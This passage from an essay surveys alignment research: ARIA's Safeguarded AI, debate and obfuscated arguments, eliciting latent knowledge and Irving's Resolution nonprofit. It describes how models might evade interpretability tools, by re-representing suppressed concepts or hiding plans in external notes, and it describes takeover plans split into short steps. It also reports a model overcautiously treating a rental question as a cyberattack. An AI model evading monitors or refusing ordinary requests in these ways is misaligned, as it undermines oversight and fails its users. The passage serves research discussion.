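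Finally, they reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that those in a world model are at least written out openly. Regulators and the public can then challenge an assumption such as the 0.1 Hz limit. This is an advantage over assumptions hidden in training data, provided the important assumptions are short enough to state and somebody can tell when they are wrong.

### Safeguarded AI and LawZero in late 2026

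ARIA's programme has changed its aims considerably. It began with a budget of £59 million and the goal of showing that powerful AI systems could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Davidad hoped this would help build a consensus that such systems should act only through gatekeepers. According to ARIA (2025), the programme cancelled a planned machine-learning phase in November 2025 because many of the capabilities that phase would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Ammann, who replaced davidad as director, writes that £18 million went instead to the modelling and verification tools.

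She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI-driven attacks are becoming more dangerous there, and formal methods have already succeeded. In an earlier American military programme, software components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take far more work as systems grew, but Ammann expects AI to change that. In its latest round, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. ARIA reviews applications for a further funding call every quarter, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

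Neither reason for the change is evidence that readable world models can't work. But software and computer chips are among the easiest things to model, because people designed them and wrote down what they should do. Success there would be little evidence that the approach works in medicine or economics. Grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials, which are still among the programme's target areas, would be a harder test. Ammann also includes scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, but says the aim there may have to shift from proving that a model is correct to proving that it is consistent.

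LawZero is still developing the full Scientist AI system. On 27 July 2026, it announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

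## What researchers believe about the claim and how it steers their work

Researchers have to choose which of these proposals to work on before anyone knows how much of a model's knowledge people could check step by step. Their statements on the question are mostly brief and imprecise. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found it plausible that "a substantial proportion" of what a model knows has a locally checkable justification, but neither they nor the other researchers discussed below attach a number to the claim. Christiano has given odds for eliciting latent knowledge (about 50%) and for finding formal explanations (less than even), but those are different questions, and both figures are compatible with people being able to check almost all of a model's knowledge or almost none of it.

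### The change of direction in 2020

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI, mainly Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, was still improving the rules of debate. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a judge could trust only small or robust arguments, and they believed many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

The researchers say their belief changed their work. They saw two ways forward: finding a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or finding reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it through debate in each case. They had been thinking about the second, using approaches such as learning the prior (the original name for imitative generalisation). They expected machine-learning experiments or theory to be more useful for this than further debates between people.

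Barnes acknowledged to Filan in April 2021, after she had stopped working on debate, that the evidence behind the change was thin. The team had become "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation" to move on, but she called the work not very solid. She wanted someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She wouldn't be very reassured if people turned out to be bad at constructing obfuscated arguments, because people don't usually think that way and models trained to debate could become much better at it.

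Barnes and Christiano also lost less by giving up debate than they would have if they had planned to train AI systems with it. Barnes said she mostly didn't expect anyone to do that, and she thought Christiano didn't either. They expected to use something closer to amplification, and studied debate because it was easier to think about and to test with people. If a dishonest strategy won in debate, amplification probably had a corresponding problem. The detailed debate rules were mainly a way to separate problems that a better rule could fix from deeper ones, so it made sense to stop when they found a deeper one.

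Barnes thought that step-by-step methods and imitative generalisation might together cover every way of knowing things, though she wasn't confident of this. She also suggested that training could affect how much of a model's knowledge people can check. People may forget their reasons for a belief because they rarely need them. A model rewarded for explaining itself might keep more of its reasoning available. But she didn't expect it to remember how well a rule of thumb had worked on every training example.

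Christiano left OpenAI and founded ARC, which published *Eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. This work is less directly connected to the 2020 conclusion. He compared the SmartVault's hidden knowledge to the kind debate can't handle, but his main objection to debate and amplification was the resources they might require. His move to latent knowledge therefore doesn't show that he had come to think humans could check less of a model's knowledge.

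### Why Irving kept working on debate

Irving knew the same evidence, having worked on the 2019 experiments and commented on drafts of the 2020 report. But when Filan (2022) asked him in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* what had happened to debate, Irving said he was still working on it.

Irving thought the full reason for a model's answer might be enormous. For example, a model might reach a conclusion by analysing 100 terabytes of data, which would take one person more than 100,000 years to read if it were all text. He wanted people and models to talk in a way that would bring out the part of the reasoning most likely to determine whether the person agreed. He said it was uncertain whether this would work with real people and real models, and he didn't estimate how often a suitable argument exists.

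This aim influenced his choice of projects. An argument tree has to end in facts that a person can check, and Irving thought there were too few facts that everybody knows. He helped develop GopherCite, a DeepMind language model that supports its answers with quotations from sources, partly so that debates could end in a wider range of facts. He had also worked on summarising articles, where the best summaries used information from outside the article to explain jargon and sometimes to convert currencies. He described GopherCite to Filan as a step towards a practical form of debate, so the link between belief and project is again one the researcher made himself.

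Irving didn't think debate would be enough without something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge. That solution would stop a model from deceiving people about basic matters, and debate would help it explain complicated reasons. With that solution alone, a model might truthfully say what it was doing but be unable to explain a conclusion drawn from 100 terabytes of data.

He also shared some of the doubts that had led Barnes and Christiano away from debate. In his comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he suggested one remedy, which was to let a model act only on knowledge that people can interpret. This would make the system safer without making more of its knowledge readable, but the system could no longer use anything people couldn't read.

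Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its alignment team published a research agenda in May 2025, one day before the safety case sketch based on debate. The prover-estimator debate protocol followed in June. It takes the first of the two routes from 2020, since it works only for stable arguments.

In online comments, Irving added that the two debaters must have similar abilities and the same rules of thumb. If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, she may make arguments that he can't answer. Irving wanted a guarantee that Bob knows whatever Alice knows, and he thought this was achievable if the two were similar and Bob could see Alice's thoughts or the information she was given. He also said that experiments since the original debate paper had been underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that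 too little empirical work had gone into the details as a result. So if the problem didn't appear in those experiments, that is weak evidence that it has gone away.

By 2026, Irving was working on a wider range of approaches. In June, he, Alex HT and colleagues announced a new nonprofit in *Sequent* and soon renamed it Resolution. Its founders came from the institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution says that scalable oversight, in which models help people supervise increasingly capable models, faces obstacles unless researchers understand which rules of thumb models are likely to learn. It also says that a safe outcome in the theory of debate is useless if practical training can't reach it.

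Resolution says it works on several approaches at once, including debate, learning theory and the heuristic arguments that ARC studies, because it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The money is also for finding evidence of why alignment is hard, so a well-supported negative result about debate would count as progress.

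Irving told Reed, an interviewer for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution and that none of the oversight methods people are using definitely works at scale. The results for prover-estimator debate are consistent with this because they require stable arguments, and many arguments may not be stable enough.

### What AI companies are relying on

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described a more demanding goal than Irving's. He hoped that every answer people rely on would ultimately rest on something where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct", so that people would defer very little to the model. He presented debate between AI systems, with a human moderator, as the main way to pursue this.

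Companies don't depend on this hope alone. Irving told Reed that their strategy mixes training models to have a good character, using models to help with supervision, and monitoring them closely. He thinks it could work but sees no strong argument that it will. This strategy could work even if people can't read much of what a model knows, as long as good behaviour carries over from the cases people can check to those they can't.

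Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, have disagreed about this since about 2018. According to Irving, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise to more good behaviour as it grew. Irving expected an abrupt change when models surpass people, because none of the training data comes from that situation.

Irving said that Sparrow, a DeepMind model, was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Reed suggested that stronger models would generalise better. Irving thought this might be true but said companies were relying on it too much. He added that Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. These are only anecdotes, but they show why he wants more than good behaviour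 in familiar cases.

Reed also recalled an argument from Rohin Shah, Irving's former colleague at DeepMind, that models won't learn to attempt world takeover because developers will mostly train them on tasks that take a week or at most a month, which is too short for takeover to be a useful strategy. Irving replied that a plan lasting years can consist of steps that each take less than a week. If Shah is right, supervisors have less need to learn everything a model knows, because it will hide fewer dangerous plans. This conclusion is an inference, and Reed's account doesn't say whether Shah used the argument to choose his research.

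### Concepts that might escape the tools

In December 2022, Christiano discussed the future of alignment with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company that published the exchange. Alfour worried that AI systems would start representing knowledge in a completely different way before researchers had time to study the change.

He gave two examples of how this could happen. Developers might find a direction in a network's activity that represents an unwanted concept and train the model not to use it, but the model could then learn to represent the concept another way. A system that can take notes on the internet might also store information there, where a tool that reads only the network would not find it.

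Christiano expected that models could already learn to avoid interpretability tools in the first way, so he thought researchers could study the problem now by training a model not to think about a certain subject and checking whether it still did. He saw no reason for the ability to appear only when models became catastrophically dangerous. Alfour replied that he expected catastrophe to result from this kind of change. Both thought models could develop representations that existing tools miss, but Alfour doubted there would be enough time for such experiments.

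The researchers agreed in principle that a model with just a pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that the model alone can't. The model and its notes together could deliberately disempower everyone, even if the model itself contained no representation of that fact. People would then have to check the model and its notes together, because they would miss the plan even if they could read the model perfectly.

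Alfour also thought people were very bad at breaking complex concepts into manageable parts without plenty of measurable feedback, and gave psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples. He was explaining why alignment research is hard, but if he is right, the same weakness would affect amplification, where people have to work out how to split up questions.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a similar concern about eliciting latent knowledge. He imagined a researcher scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. The researcher might learn to read hunger and vision in the scans, but no longer be able to interpret them when humans suddenly began to accumulate knowledge through culture. A reporter trained on an AI system might fail in the same way if the system's abilities grew suddenly.

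Christiano replied that ARC wants the reporter to keep up with the model through every small step of training, so that it never has to decode a fully trained model with unfamiliar thinking from scratch. He asked for a specific kind of thinking that would defeat this approach, and said the examples he had considered didn't seem to. Another commenter objected that describing the problem so concretely might be the hard part. So Christiano and Soares also disagreed about how much weight to give a danger that nobody can yet describe precisely.

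### When belief and priority come apart

Some researchers say why they chose their work, but in other cases the connection to their beliefs has to be inferred:

| Researcher and date | View | Work that followed | Is the link stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Many important decisions lack arguments small or robust enough to trust. | Learning the prior | Yes |
| Christiano, 2021 | Methods that explain everything to people may cost too much. | Eliciting latent knowledge | Yes, but the link to the 2020 conclusion is partly inferred |
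| Irving, 2022 | Full explanations may be enormous, so people should see the part that matters. | GopherCite, then new debate protocols | Yes for GopherCite, inferred for the protocols |
| Bowman, undated | Answers people rely on should rest on something they fully understand. | Debate with a human moderator | Yes |
| Irving and colleagues, 2026 | No single approach is highly likely to succeed. | Several approaches at Resolution | Yes |

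Christiano and Irving both accept that obfuscated arguments are a serious problem for debate, and neither wants to rely on an ordinary network to generalise safely. But they apply different standards. Christiano looks for a method that works even in the worst case, whereas Resolution allows for pursuing several approaches that might all fail. Barnes also thought Irving was more likely than she or Christiano to expect developers to use something like debate in practice, which gave him more reason to repair it.

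Researchers' plans also depend on how soon they expect superintelligence. Resolution thinks it could arrive within a few years. If separate groups share ideas only every six months, they have few chances to learn from each other before then. Resolution therefore wants several kinds of researchers in one organisation and is investing heavily in AI systems that can do some of the research. A researcher who held the same views about checkable knowledge but expected to have 30 years might reasonably start with one difficult theoretical problem.

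Automated research raises the original question again. Resolution says that good researchers rely on tacit knowledge to decide which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that they acquire it through long experience and close mentoring. This knowledge is much like the radiologist's. Models don't yet have as much of it as the best researchers, and Resolution warns that some mistakes in work guided by such judgement will be very hard to catch. Its plan uses both proofs and experiments to filter out false progress. These can show that a result is wrong but can't fully justify the choice to pursue it.

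Working on interpretability is especially weak evidence of what a researcher believes about the claim. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that interpretability would be useful even to people who think we will never learn everything a model knows. A crude tool might show that a model is thinking about a subject it shouldn't be, or is planning when nobody wanted it to plan. She thought there might be a period when a model can consider deception but isn't yet good enough to get away with it, and that better tools would make people more likely to notice in time. A researcher could likewise have worked on the 2025 and 2026 audits for hidden goals while expecting most of the network to remain unreadable.
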